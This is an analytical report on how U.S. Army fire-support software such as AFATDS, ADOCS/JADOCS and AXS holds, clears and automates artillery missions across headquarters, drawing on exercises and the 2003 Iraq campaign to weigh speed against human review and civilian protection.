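The most cautious setting is "All", which makes an operator review every mission. Boatner warned that fires could not be responsive if every headquarters let its intervention points default to "All". He wanted commanders to aim for "management by exception", in which the software stops certain kinds of mission for review and passes the rest.

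He gave no times, but simple arithmetic supports him. If the four headquarters in the brigade example each took 30 seconds to review a mission, the guns would get it two minutes late, even with no queue. There would also be a queue, because at the 120 requests an hour in the AFATDS design specification, a brigade would receive one every 30 seconds. An operator who needed a minute to review each one would fall 60 missions behind in the first hour. If the rules held only one mission in four for review, the same operator would spend half the hour on them and keep up.

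A mission can also end because it waited too long. Moran and Swayne compared one AFATDS setting to a shot clock. The staff sets a time limit for each type of target, and a mission against a highly mobile target lapses if nobody processes it fast enough to have a good chance of hitting. A headquarters that holds too many missions for review will therefore lose some targets even though nobody decided against firing on them.

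Moran and Swayne, writing about counterfire (shooting back at enemy artillery), took the idea further than Boatner's brigade did. A radar tracks incoming shells, calculates where they came from and reports the position to AFATDS. AFATDS compares that position with the control measures and looks up the type of weapon on the target list. If the weapon is listed, AFATDS creates a fire mission and sends it directly to the firing unit "without user intervention". Moran and Swayne wrote that the decisions about clearance and where to concentrate fires "are made in advance".

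The division prepared for automatic missions by starting the radar zone three kilometers beyond the coordinated fire line. Rockets endangered an area two kilometers around the target, so this left a kilometer to spare. Moran tested the procedure in an exercise at Fort Irwin in April 2001, but the article did not report how many missions went through automatically or how many of those an operator would have stopped.

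The drawback is that a mission can go through without anyone reviewing it, under settings that no longer suit it or never did. For example, to keep the radar's memory from filling, an operator could switch on a function that merged all detections within a radius of 238 meters into one average position. Moran and Swayne acknowledged that this could produce a target more than 200 meters from any real gun. A staff officer in the chain might compare that position with a map or a drone picture. When the mission goes straight from radar to launcher, the launcher crew has little besides the order and the location to judge it by.

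Target categories also cause trouble. AFATDS uses only its own target types, so the staff has to decide which type fits each enemy vehicle. The 4th Infantry Division's list put bulldozers and mine-clearing vehicles under "Armor, Light", so a rule that passes attacks on light armor also passes attacks on bulldozers. The division may have wanted this in a war against a mechanized army, but the same rule could be wrong a month later in a town where contractors are clearing rubble. Boatner urged the intelligence, operations and fire support staffs to agree on how they matched enemy equipment to AFATDS types.

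Boatner's main safeguard was to keep two kinds of mission from being processed automatically. As a general rule, every fire support element and fire direction center should review missions that AFATDS recommends denying, and fire support elements should also hold missions that require clearance. The 4th Infantry Division included both in its four standard rules. The other two rules held immediate and "as acquired" missions "of a specified value", but Boatner did not say whether this meant above or below that value.

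Holding a mission that needs clearance protects the people the control measure is there for, while holding a recommended denial protects the soldiers who requested fire. Otherwise, the software could deny their request without anyone else knowing they had made it.

According to Odierno and Swingle, AFATDS kept a flagged mission on hold until every affected headquarters had cleared it. Boatner's reason for adding an intervention point was to avoid "losing visibility of missions pending coordination". Together, the two articles suggest that a flagged mission would wait even without the clearance rule's intervention point, which made sure the staff knew it was waiting. In the 1995 missile scenario from the Air Land Sea Application Center, by contrast, the operator saw the amber warning and had to press "OK" before the request for coordination went out.

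Neither safeguard helps when the software detects no problem, for example because a patrol is missing from the stored control measures. A rule also does not guarantee careful review, because an operator may approve the prompt out of habit.

### Judgment in advance

Under management by exception, the commander uses the system's settings to decide in advance which launchers the artillery may attack without further approval, rather than deciding on each mission individually.

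Some judgments can be made soundly before a battle. By then a commander knows which unit is making the main attack, which shells are running short and which enemy weapons matter most. The staff can test the resulting choices in a war game and discuss them without being under fire. Major General Leon LaPorte and Odierno wrote in Field Artillery that, for a large computer-simulated exercise, the 1st Cavalry Division decided in advance which targets it would attack at once and which needed confirmation. They added that it preferred to shoot at questionable targets, provided they were cleared, rather than let them go. It is better for a general to make that decision about risk openly than for a tired operator to make it repeatedly by default.

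Other judgments depend on facts that do not exist before the mission begins. A setting made on Monday cannot account for a bus that stops at the road junction on Thursday. The staff can write a rule that holds every attack near a town, but a person must then decide whether to attack with the bus there.

Both divisions decided some missions individually for this sort of reason. The 1st Cavalry Division had a procedure for turning almost all its artillery on one target. Because this left few guns for anything else, a brigade commander had to request it by radio, and only the division commander or one deputy could approve it. The division used it 13 times in the exercise. In its 2001 exercise, the 4th Infantry Division was concerned about civilians. Allen explained in Field Artillery that the division drew its hundreds of areas around towns and protected sites to trigger an approval process.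 A flagged mission went to one of a few senior officers, who heard from a military lawyer and the civil affairs staff about the enemy weapon, the harm it was doing and the likely damage. The lawyer then recorded the decision and the circumstances. These control measures worked as a kind of intervention rule that used location to select the missions a senior officer should see.

Odierno and Swingle insisted that AFATDS "is not an automated decision maker". That was a fair description of a system that organized information and recommended weapons, but it fits the counterfire procedure of 2001 less well. In that procedure, people chose the target types, the zone and the control measures, but nobody on the staff decided to attack a particular gun. The same is true of "trigger events", which Ellis and McCormick expected in the 1997 version of AFATDS and which Boatner described as available in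 2002. For instance, an operator could set AFATDS to start the fire plan prepared for a certain approach if enemy scouts appeared there.

### Who controls the settings

If the settings hold so much of the commander's judgment, it matters who can write and change them. Boatner wanted the maneuver commander, or the senior artillery officer acting as fire support coordinator, to approve them. He borrowed the term "Commander's Criteria" from TACFIRE, where it referred to six messages that set how to attack a target. The name implied that the commander had personally approved their content. Boatner's list for AFATDS covered the unit's written procedures for digital operations, the weights for mission value, the target list, the buffer distances, the limits on shells and firing units, the preferred methods of attack, and the intervention points.

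The 4th Infantry Division's fire support element worked with the artillery's fire control element to publish a digital attack guidance matrix, a table of target types with their scores, time limits and preferred weapons. The matrix was part of the division's fire support orders and modified the standing procedures for each operation. Boatner wanted these settings, like the buffer distances, to be uniform across a unit, because predictable results would give commanders the confidence to process missions with less human intervention.

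Odierno and Swingle described a looser arrangement in the 1st Cavalry Division. Fire support elements entered the target list and priorities, while the artillery staff entered the list of units and their preferences. The division sent the common database to the brigades, and from there it went to the fire direction centers. Subordinate units then adjusted it to suit their commander's guidance and the local situation.

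A battalion fighting in a town may need stricter rules than one in open country, and it knows this before the division does. But if battalions can loosen their rules as well as tighten them, a division commander who approved one set of intervention points may be fighting with several. Boatner wrote that the 4th Infantry Division adjusted its four standard rules to the tactical situation, but he didn't say who could order a change during a battle or how other headquarters would learn of it. Allen's lawyers recorded each decision to attack a target in a protected area. Neither Boatner nor Odierno and Swingle described a comparable record of changes to the rules, although the rules affected far more missions than the lawyers' decisions did.

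Current doctrine covers the commander's guidance in broader terms. The Army's *FM 3-09* treats fire support guidance as part of planning, alongside the commander's intent. The joint manual *JP 3-09* expanded the subjects that a joint force commander's guidance should cover to include procedures for separating fires and coordinating across boundaries. A staff still has to translate such guidance into weights, thresholds and holds, so the Army's instruction to confirm intervention points in rehearsals is very important.

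Public documents that set out the intervention rules for AXS are hard to find. Breaking Defense (2025) described the many gates a mission must pass before it reaches a howitzer, during which the target may leave. The test version of AXS was meant to speed up this process and take over some of the analysis from soldiers and staff. After the first rocket launch through AXS, the U.S. Army said the program had shown it could "automate fires execution". Neither statement specifies which missions will wait for an operator.

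The answer depends partly on what kind of analysis AXS performs. Military & Aerospace Electronics associated if-then rules like those in AFATDS with tasks that require consistency and transparency. A staff officer can read the rule about "as acquired" missions below 50 and work out which missions it will hold. If AXS ranks or filters missions by a method the staff cannot work through this way, a commander could approve the settings without being able to foresee their effect.

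In Boatner's brigade, the rule that held flagged missions belonged to the fire support elements, and the rule that held cannon missions belonged to the artillery battalion. DefenseScoop reported three separate versions of AXS, so those rules could end up in different programs. Somebody would then have to make sure that when one program passes a mission, the other is still set to check it.

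## How several headquarters clear one mission

When AFATDS flags a mission for violating a control measure, someone at the other headquarters responsible for that measure has to approve or deny it. A 1995 example by Hughes, in which an Army missile's path crossed an air corridor, shows how the designers expected this to work. After the corps operator presses "OK" on the amber warning, AFATDS sends a coordination request to the Army liaison team at the air operations center, which runs the theater's air campaign. The liaison operator presses a handshake icon that appears on the display, then approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the mission goes digitally to the firing unit.

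The liaison team had entered the corridor in AFATDS but did not control the aircraft that used it, so it had to settle the matter with the air center's combat operations division. Hughes expected the Air Force's planning software, CTAPS, to take such requests digitally in the future. Until then, the digital request went no further than the liaison team, and pressing "approve" recorded an agreement that people had reached in some other way.

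Hughes also described an "optimum system" in which the software would find the conflict and send the request without operator action at the corps, so the liaison operator would be the only person in the exchange. Leaving out the corps operator matters little for the air corridor, because the liaison team knows more about the aircraft. But the corps operator might know that the enemy launcher had moved or that a friendly patrol was close to it. That operator would see the mission only if an intervention point held it for another reason.

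The exchange suits a mission with one conflict and one owner. A long-range missile can conflict with several owners at once, including the unit that holds the ground, airspace users and perhaps a special operations team near the target. AFATDS held such a mission until every owner had cleared it, but neither Hughes nor Odierno and Swingle described a screen where the owners could follow each other's answers.

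### One record, many approvals

JADOCS starts from the shared view. It began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was still called ADOCS during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense Update's *Automated Deep Operations Coordination System*, an undated and promotional description, lists several "managers" in the program. One lets headquarters across a joint command create, vet and coordinate an urgent target, then attack it. Another handles requests for airspace, which users can separate by time, altitude, zone or corridor. Neighboring and higher headquarters can modify these requests, whereas Hughes's liaison operator could only approve or deny them.

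Defense Update does not explain how each headquarters records its approval, but a network that American forces in Korea used at about the same time shows one way to do it. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) reproduced the guide to this network. Staffs shared an electronic worksheet for each target, stored in an ordinary office database on a common server, and users of both ADOCS and AFATDS could open the accompanying website. Each worksheet moved through a series of states, and different people had the right to change its state.

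| Step | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Nominate the target | One designated authority in each component (land, air or naval force) |
| Authorize prosecution | The component in whose area the target lay |
| Clear execution | The component that controlled the attacking weapon |

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher appears in the land component's area and aircraft are the best way to attack it. The land component authorizes the attack and the air component clears its execution, and neither can do the other's step. The weapon's owner was responsible for the "clear execution" step, although the name could be mistaken for permission from the owner of the ground.

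A shared record can save time by letting headquarters work simultaneously. If the airspace staff needs five minutes, the ground owner three and the lawyer two, they take ten minutes working one after another and five working at the same time. The gain shrinks when one answer depends on another. Staff cannot clear a weapon's route until someone has chosen the weapon, which is why the Korean worksheet kept its steps in order.

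These examples are old because the current procedures are not public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the American services' shared manual on the subject, has restricted distribution.

### Korea, Kuwait and Iraq

An Army publicity article, *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* (Bailey, 2014), described a new link between JADOCS and the South Korean military's command system. The South Korean army had taken over the counterfire mission from American forces, and the link let the Americans follow the battle and receive additional calls for fire. Janes later reported that South Korea had also connected JADOCS to its own upgraded fires system, JFOS-K, which now covered naval and air weapons as well as the army's.

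In Kuwait, the American headquarters that planned long-range attacks used several separate programs. *Fighting Deep with Joint Fires*, which Sevalia and Sims wrote before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, does not mention ADOCS. Their cell built control measures in AFATDS, read the daily air tasking order in CTAPS and watched friendly and enemy positions in a third program. AFATDS had only a limited connection with CTAPS. To divert an aircraft to a more important target, the cell sent a request to the air commander through the Army liaison team at the air operations center. For targets that might soon disappear, the cell kept direct links to sensors and firing units through AFATDS and by voice.

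The Third Infantry Division used both ADOCS and AFATDS in Iraq in 2003. According to its after-action report, the division's artillery headquarters at one point tracked enemy guns on ADOCS, displayed friendly units in another program and sent its counterfire missions through AFATDS. Over the campaign, the headquarters monitored twelve information systems, most of which could not exchange data. The division praised ADOCS as a planning tool, but a fire support cell in its rear area, equipped with ADOCS and a telephone, could watch missions across the division without being able to reach a firing unit digitally. The cell therefore cleared fires with the neighboring 101st Airborne Division by telephone or radio.

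The division also changed who took part in clearance. Iraqi forces often placed guns and rockets beside schools, mosques and hospitals. When radar located a gun, staff at the division's forward command post plotted it on ADOCS against the no-strike list, then on detailed imagery. If the gun was within 500 meters of a listed place or in a town, they checked whether its shells were landing near friendly troops and consulted a military lawyer. If civilian damage was likely, they asked the corps for approval.

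As the war went on, the division's counterfire officer began clearing these missions directly with the brigade that held the ground, bypassing the forward command post. The software stayed the same, so the time saved came from removing a headquarters. This made sense when the brigade knew the ground best. The report does not explain whether the brigade also took over the no-strike check and the lawyer's review, which had taken place at the forward command post.

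By 2014, AFATDS and JADOCS could pass targets to each other. Bailey described a brigade officer who receives a target in AFATDS, decides whether it meets the criteria for a joint target and sends it to JADOCS for others to see. She also wrote that the Army would merge the two systems into one web-based program, but the Army later planned separate successors.

### Why the air is harder to clear

A piece of ground usually has one owner, but several users share the air above it. A jet flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute, so a minute-old position is of little use. Pilots don't have AFATDS, so a controller has to reach them by radio before the airspace is actually clear.

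U.S. Joint Forces Command reprinted a checklist from an American unit in the Middle East that used the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a long-range missile fired from rocket launchers. When an urgent target appeared, operations officers, an airspace officer, a lawyer and a special operations representative gathered around one map. Three of the five entries in the final clearance concerned airspace, including one that gave the start and end times of the period when the air was clear. Of the other two, one recorded the lawyer's agreement, and the other gave the launcher's readiness and the missile's time of flight.

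The Third Infantry Division described how software could give the airspace staff an exact request. The headquarters sends the mission to the launcher but tells the crew to wait for a separate command to fire. The launcher's fire control system computes the missile's trajectory and, from that, a danger area for aircraft, defined by four points on the ground and an altitude. The system sends this area to AFATDS, and the airspace staff can close the airspace inside it for the few minutes needed. The headquarters then orders "fire". With this sequence, the staff doesn't have to check airspace before the trajectory is known, but the launcher must stand ready while the staff clears the airspace.

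In Iraq, the corps instead told planners to reserve a box seven kilometers by seven, up to 60,000 feet, around each area from which launchers might fire. These boxes, each about 900 cubic kilometers, were always in force, and helicopter routes had to go around them. After complaints, the corps moved the launchers to the edges of the division's area, where few friendly troops could protect them. The division argued that the danger areas AFATDS generated were much smaller and would apply only while a missile was in the air.

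The division was probably right about the space, but a permanent box has the advantage of working without communications, because everyone knows about it beforehand. A box that opens and closes for each missile depends on a message reaching every aircraft in time, and in Iraq the messages were often late. According to StrategyPage, which published the division's report, keeping danger areas and air routes apart was "a constant struggle" for the division's 4th Brigade. The corps artillery changed launcher positions at the last minute. Staffs sent out the corrections quickly by AFATDS, ADOCS and the Army's airspace software, but this left no time to work out how each change affected the other measures.

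Since then, the Army and Air Force have put their controllers in the same room. The Joint Air Ground Integration Center (JAGIC) is a cell in a division's command post where Army fire support, aviation, air defense and airspace staff sit with Air Force controllers who direct aircraft supporting the division. When the airspace authority assigns the division a block of air, usually from the ground up to a set altitude, the cell can clear missions within it without asking the air operations center. An artillery officer can speak directly to the controller who has the pilots on the radio. Hughes's missile might still need approval from a higher headquarters, because long-range missiles climb far above the normal top of such a block.

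The idea has some support from 2003, when the division's air liaison officer and fire support element cleared targets together. StrategyPage reproduces the division's claim that, as a result, close air support caused no friendly-fire incidents in 925 sorties. Even if every sortie carried the same independent risk, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 300. The division also did not compare its results with those of a unit whose officers worked separately. Doctrine has meanwhile given airspace a firmer place, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "synchronize and integrate fires and airspace" to the tasks of joint fires in the 2019 edition of *JP 3-09*.

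### Missions that cross between armies

Allied headquarters have to exchange missions between software systems that different countries wrote. A multinational program, Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities (ASCA), maintains a common protocol for these exchanges. Each country keeps its own software and builds one interface to the protocol. A German observer can enter a request in ADLER, and AFATDS can receive it as a fire mission for an American launcher. The protocol carries requests for fire, target data, control measures and reports on the state of firing units. The U.S. Army listed German, French, Turkish and Italian systems as partners for AFATDS in its budget papers for 2013.

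Connecting six national systems through one common protocol takes six interfaces, while a separate link for every pair of countries takes fifteen. But a translated message can carry only what both programs can represent. If one army attaches a buffer distance to the weapon and another attaches it to the no-fire area, each can receive the other's area correctly and still flag different missions.

Security rules also limit the exchange. The American command in Europe expected to run coalition targeting on a network that allies could use but, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command, warned that this might be slower because some intelligence was for Americans only. An ally may then have to approve an attack without seeing all the evidence, or wait until the rest is released.

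Where no interface exists, people copy the data by hand. Years ago, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the U.S. government, ran simulation experiments on urgent targets and found that staff had to enter target data manually as it moved between American systems. In many cases the systems also used inconsistent formats to identify and number targets. If someone mistypes the coordinates, an automated clearance check will test the wrong place, and so will a second headquarters that receives the same coordinates.

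### From messages to shared data

AFATDS keeps a database at each headquarters and updates it by message. When a battalion draws a no-fire area, a copy has to reach every other headquarters that might fire there. With ten headquarters, that means nine deliveries. If each delivery succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 9 percent of changes will leave at least one database out of date until somebody resends the message.

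NGC2, the Army's new command system, replaces this exchange with a common body of data. The fires, airspace and intelligence staffs use different applications that read and write the same records. When a battalion moves a no-fire area, it changes one record, and the other applications display the new position when they next read it, so nobody has to remember to send the aviation brigade a copy. In a system like this, a staff can also request coordination by changing the status of a mission that everyone can already see, much as on the Korean worksheet.

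Field headquarters lose their connections, however, so they need local copies of the shared data. According to the CAP theorem in computer science, a shared database whose parts are cut off from one another cannot both answer every request and guarantee that every answer is current. A brigade that loses its link can check missions against the last data it received or stop checking them until the link returns. Better software can shorten these breaks and mark the old data clearly, but someone still has to decide whether to use that data or wait.

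AXS also has separate versions for fire support, tactical fire direction and technical fire direction, which AFATDS handled in one large program. For the attack on the road junction, the brigade's fire support element would use the fire support version to check the target and coordinate with the neighboring battalion. The artillery battalion would use the tactical fire direction version to choose the guns, the shell and the number of rounds. The technical fire direction version would then compute the charge, direction and elevation.

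The developers build these functions as small, connected services so they can change one without re-releasing the whole program. This design also creates more connections that can fail. A battery that loses its link could still compute firing data from a local copy of the ballistics library, but if the check against the neighbor's no-fire area runs somewhere else, the guns could be ready to fire while the check is unavailable. Public accounts of AXS do not explain what it does in that case.

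As of October 2026, both generations, AFATDS and AXS, are in use, and the contract to upgrade AFATDS runs until December 2029. For some years, then, a division with AXS, such as the 4th Infantry Division, may still have to send a mission to a neighbor with AFATDS, and control measures will still pass between the two as messages.

### When no answer comes

Each clearance procedure needs a rule for whether silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as refusal, a broken radio can stop an attack that troops urgently need, but if it counts as approval, a broken radio can prevent someone from objecting. American practice has used both rules.

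| Situation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Coordination request for a mission that AFATDS has flagged | The mission stays on hold |
| Urgent request for air support, copied to each headquarters on its way up | The request proceeds |
| Attack by aircraft in a kill box short of the fire support coordination line, Iraq 2003 | Barred unless a controller directs the aircraft |
| Attack by aircraft in a kill box beyond that line, Iraq 2003 | Allowed |
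| Launcher told to wait for the command to fire | The launcher does not fire |

Suppose a mission needs answers from five headquarters, and each has a 95 percent chance of being reachable. All five can answer only 77 percent of the time, so if silence means refusal, almost a quarter of harmless missions stall. If silence means approval, none of them stall, but a headquarters with a valid objection has a 5 percent chance of being unable to send it. The better rule depends on how often headquarters object and how much harm their objections prevent. Treating silence as refusal is safer for an attack beside a village, but it is less clearly right when troops are under fire.

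The kill box rules in the table applied this reasoning to areas on a map. The Third Infantry Division quoted them from the procedures of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. Boxes short of the fire support coordination line, where friendly troops were likely to be, stayed closed unless the land commander opened them, while boxes beyond the line stayed open unless he closed them. These defaults were meant to protect troops on the near side and leave aircraft free to attack on the far side when he gave no order.

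Joint doctrine added an exception for broken communications. Anyone attacking beyond the line had to inform the commanders affected, but in exceptional circumstances, failure to reach them did not rule out the attack. The division read this as applying in both directions. If the air commander could not contact the division, he could strike enemy units that were attacking his forces from beyond the line in the division's zone. If the division's troops came under effective fire from beyond the line and could not reach higher headquarters, they could shoot back. One failed link could allow both to fire into the same area without either knowing about the other. The doctrine acknowledged that skipping coordination might increase the risk of friendly fire.

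A default only works if people follow it, and the division complained that V Corps, its own higher headquarters, did not. It said the corps repeatedly sent aircraft against targets in the division's zone, short of the line, without asking for the kill boxes to be opened. It also reported that the corps often did not separate these attacks from the division's own air support and did not obtain positive clearance. The Association of the United States Army's *Joint Fires as They Were Meant to Be* gives a much more favorable account of the same operations and calls them uniquely successful, in part because they avoided friendly fire. Both accounts can be true, because aircraft can attack for weeks without proper clearance and hit no friendly troops, especially over ground that those troops have not reached yet.

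Approvals also need a rule for lost communications, because the owner of a measure may want to withdraw an approval after the link has failed. Without an end time, the approval stays in force until a cancellation gets through. The American checklist for missiles handled this by giving the airspace clearance an end time. If the missile had not flown by then, the clearance lapsed and the staff had to ask again.

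### How two copies come to differ

Besides missed messages, fast movement can leave two headquarters with different versions of a control measure. In Iraq, troops sometimes moved faster than the procedure for changing the map. The Third Infantry Division advanced 350 kilometers in 48 hours, or about 7 kilometers an hour, while the fire support coordination line moved with the daily air tasking order. For much of the campaign the line was 140 kilometers ahead, a distance the division would have covered in about 19 hours at that pace. During the six hours' notice that Sevalia and Sims required for moving the line in Kuwait, the division would have advanced another 44 kilometers.

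Twice, the division's coordinated fire line, which it kept just ahead of its own troops, ended up beyond the fire support coordination line. Artillery had to ask before firing between the two lines because friendly troops might be near, but the kill box rules let aircraft attack there without a controller. The division concluded that this could easily have led to attacks on its forward units. The conflict came from the lines' positions relative to each other, so checking one mission against one measure would not have found it, even if every database held both lines exactly as their owners drew them. Defense Update claimed that ADOCS could show which planned targets would be exposed or covered by moving the line, but the division did not report using this function.

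Two staffs can also read identical data differently. V Corps used "G day" for the day of the ground attack but sometimes started it at midnight and sometimes at 03:00, when the air tasking day began. One draft order put the start of ground reconnaissance at 01:00 on G day, which could mean either the first hour of the day or the 22nd, a difference the division put at 22 hours. A no-fire area with a start time written this way would have been in force at one headquarters but not yet at the other. Software that stores a full date and time avoids this, provided the operator who converts the order into a date picks the right meaning.

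Users may be unable to tell that the data on their screens is out of date. The ADOCS server in the division's rear area showed current events only while the main server was online to send updates. In Korea, the worksheet did not always update automatically, so the guide that U.S. Joint Forces Command reprinted told users always to press "Refresh" before making a decision. A user who forgot could have approved an attack based on an earlier version, with nothing on the worksheet to show that it had changed. Showing the age of the data beside each measure would help, and a stricter design could block approval if the record had changed since the user opened it.

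### Back to voice and charts

Headquarters sometimes fall back on voice even when no equipment has broken. In Iraq, the Third Infantry Division's ordinary radios reached 20 to 25 kilometers, but two of its brigades were at one point about 270 kilometers apart. Satellite radios covered the distance, but their channels were too narrow for digital messages. AFATDS worked adequately over the Army's larger field network once units had stopped and set up. The artillery headquarters switched off its AFATDS computers when it moved because the trucks carrying them could not power them on the road. It later rebuilt two smaller vehicles so that the operations staff could keep AFATDS running during a move.

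The division had planned for this. Staff refined targets on ADOCS and read the changes over the satellite radio to units without a digital link. When the headquarters was traveling in vehicles, the staff did everything by voice. Its armored command vehicles also carried the charts and reporting procedures of a stationary command post. In the Middle East missile procedure, the staff normally reported an urgent target by secure voice, even when the classified network was available, and kept the network as the backup.

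An advantage of clearance by voice is that the person who answers can mention that a patrol is late or that refugees are on the road, which an "approve" button can't convey. But voice is a poor way to send coordinates. A no-fire area with four corners, each a ten-digit grid reference, takes forty digits, and the division warned that without good data links, units would transpose coordinates. If a clerk writes 21 instead of 12 in the kilometer digits of an easting, one corner of the area moves nine kilometers.

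A staff officer may notice on a paper map that the resulting shape is absurd, but judging by its designers' published rules, AFATDS would accept any valid coordinates and check missions against the distorted area. Someone also has to enter changes to the control measures when the link returns. Until then, the software checks each mission against the measures as they stood before the link failed.

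## How much time automation saves

When an army reports that new software has made its artillery faster, it may be timing anything from the transfer of a message between two computers to the whole interval between seeing a target and hitting it. For the enemy vehicles at the road junction, that interval has six parts. The observer locates the vehicles and sends a request. Staff and software then rank the target, choose a weapon and pass the mission along. Someone may have to clear the mission with a neighboring unit or an airspace user. A fire direction center computes the firing solution. The crew lays the gun (sets the barrel's direction and elevation) and loads it. Finally, the shell flies to the junction.

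### The fastest a mission can go

Cass (2021), a U.S. Army major, gave ideal times for some of these parts in *Trigger Math*, written to teach fire support officers how early to call for fire. In his example, a request goes from a platoon's observer to the company, to the fire support elements of the battalion and the brigade, to the artillery battalion, to the firing platoon and finally to the howitzer. Each of the six transfers should ideally take 10 seconds, for a total of one minute. The howitzer crew then needs at least 45 seconds to fire the first round. These are planning figures, and Cass reported no measurements to support them.

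The shell's flight adds to this time. In the earlier simplified example, which ignores air resistance, a shell fired 20 kilometers stays in the air for about 64 seconds with the barrel at 45 degrees and 39 seconds at 20 degrees. The whole mission therefore takes roughly two and a half to three minutes if nothing goes wrong and no headquarters has to consult another.

Software can't shorten a shell's flight time, but the crew can by firing at a lower angle. In Baghdad in 2003, the Third Infantry Division fired its artillery at low angles because many of its targets were close to friendly troops and it preferred the quicker response, although it thought high-angle fire might have made some missions more effective.

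Cass turned the delay into a distance, so that an officer can pick the point on a road at which an approaching enemy should trigger the call:

distance = (transmission + processing + flight + time for the effect to build) × speed

"Processing" here means the firing unit's own work up to the first round. The last term in the brackets covers things like smoke spreading into a screen. In the slower of the two ideal cases, the mission takes 169 seconds, and an enemy column moving at 5 meters a second covers about 850 meters in that time.

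The formula does not include time for clearance. This is reasonable for a planned target, which the staff can clear beforehand. But if an officer used the formula for a moving column that had just appeared, and someone had to telephone a neighboring unit for clearance before firing, the shells would land behind the column.

### Why people set the pace

Waiting for a person, such as during a call to a neighboring unit, can account for most of the average delay even when few missions require it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 percent of missions are processed and cleared automatically in 5 seconds, while the other 20 percent wait 300 seconds for a person. The mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 300 = 64 seconds, and the missions that wait contribute 60 of those seconds. A new program that does the automatic part in 1 second would only reduce the mean to 60.8 seconds.

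The program's developers could still truthfully call it five times as fast, because the median mission now takes 1 second instead of 5, but troops whose mission fell among the 20 percent would notice no difference.

| Change | Mean time |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0 seconds |
| Automatic part takes 1 second | 60.8 seconds |
| Automatic part takes no time at all | 60.0 seconds |
| People answer in 150 seconds | 34.0 seconds |
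| Only 10 percent of missions wait for a person | 34.5 seconds |

The last two changes save about the same time but carry different risks. If people answer twice as fast, perhaps because they have better radios, they still review the same missions. Halving the number of missions that wait for a person means someone has decided that the rest no longer need review. That may be harmless if the staff has deleted no-fire areas around empty villages, but it is riskier if the staff has narrowed the buffers.

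Faster software in one place can also lengthen the wait in another. At the 120 requests an hour in the AFATDS design specification, if 20 percent need five minutes of an operator's attention each, those 24 missions create two hours of work every hour, enough to occupy two operators fully. If quicker handheld devices let observers send 180 requests an hour, the same two operators receive 36 such missions, finish 24, and fall another 12 behind every hour. If most of the five minutes is spent waiting for a neighbor's answer, one operator can follow several missions at once, but the neighbor's staff may then become the bottleneck.

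### AFATDS from its first test to Iraq

Hughes, writing just after the 1995 operational test of AFATDS, promised that automatic coordination would let commanders attack targets "in the fastest time possible", but he gave no times. A year later, Odierno and Swingle wrote in Field Artillery that AFATDS had made clearance in the 1st Cavalry Division quicker and more reliable, but they gave no times either.

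In the division's computer-simulated exercise, one program of fires to open a gap in the enemy's defenses took 82 missions and 2,361 rockets, and it destroyed 28 artillery systems and 96 combat vehicles. LaPorte and Odierno published these totals in the same issue and warned against drawing too many conclusions from a simulation. They did not publish how long a request took to reach a launcher.

This report has no measured times from the 4th Infantry Division's digital exercises in 2001 or from Korean counterfire, though the armies involved may well have recorded some. For the 2001 exercises, Boatner reported only the brigade commanders' impression that their fires were responsive.

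The Third Infantry Division's report on Iraq gives two estimates of time saved on clearance. Clearing counterfire directly with the brigade that held the ground, without going through the forward command post, saved "a few minutes" per engagement. The division also sent missions to its rocket launchers before clearance was complete, with orders to wait for the command to fire, and estimated that this saved at least five minutes each time. If a headquarters denied the mission, the staff ended it.

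The second estimate roughly indicates how long clearance took. Clearing the mission and preparing the launcher at the same time, rather than one after the other, saves as much time as the shorter of the two steps takes. A saving of at least five minutes therefore implies that each step took at least five minutes. This assumes that the two overlapped completely and that the division's estimate was sound, but the division did not say how it arrived at the number. Even so, five minutes is far longer than any of the automatic steps in Cass's chain.

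Both gains came from changes in procedure, and the division never said the software had become faster. It also reported that clearing counterfire was "tedious" at the start of the war, and that the time needed to destroy enemy guns fell drastically once the staff had decided which weapon to use in each case.

The division also argued that clearing a small, temporary danger area for each long-range missile would add only a few seconds to an urgent mission. But it was predicting how its preferred procedure would perform, because the corps had imposed large permanent boxes instead. The prediction also assumed that the airspace staff would answer almost at once.

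The total time for an air attack can depend heavily on things other than computing. Planned strikes beyond the fire support coordination line took 72 to 96 hours from nomination to execution because they went through the daily air tasking cycle. By then the targets had often moved, and on one occasion aircraft attacked 200 empty revetments (earth shelters for vehicles). Software that cut ten minutes from a 72-hour process would not have prevented this. The corps did better against moving targets by looking for them with drones and redirecting aircraft already in the air.

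Measuring time only until the first round lands may also be a mistake. Early in the urban fighting, observers left out the instruction to aim all guns at a single point, and crews sometimes had to repeat the mission to get the desired effect. Halfway through the battle, the division made the instruction part of the request. This made repeat missions much rarer, though it didn't make any step faster.

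### Delays at the training center

At the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, units fight a large mock battle against a resident opposing force while full-time trainers observe. The trainers' accounts describe delays far longer than Cass's ideal.

Cass describes an exercise in which a company fire support officer called for fire on a planned group of targets as an infantry platoon left its last cover. The company's mortars fired effectively, but the battalion's mortars were late and the artillery took 15 minutes. By then, several vehicles had been ruled destroyed and the platoon out of action. An enemy moving at 5 meters a second would have covered 4.5 kilometers in those 15 minutes.

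The 15 minutes run from the call to the first artillery rounds, so they include every part of the mission except finding the target. Cass uses the story to show that the officer called too late, and he does not break the time down by step. A broken radio link or an unready battery could have caused the delay just as easily as slow clearance.

In the same 2021 issue of the artillery's journal, Nemec and Caldwell, two of the center's senior fire support trainers, suggested that much of the time was lost because units struggled to keep the digital link between observer and guns working and went straight to voice, especially in intense fighting and when time was short. In principle, the two wrote, a digital request passes instantly through the intervention points, control measures and gunnery computations and arrives at the guns as an order.

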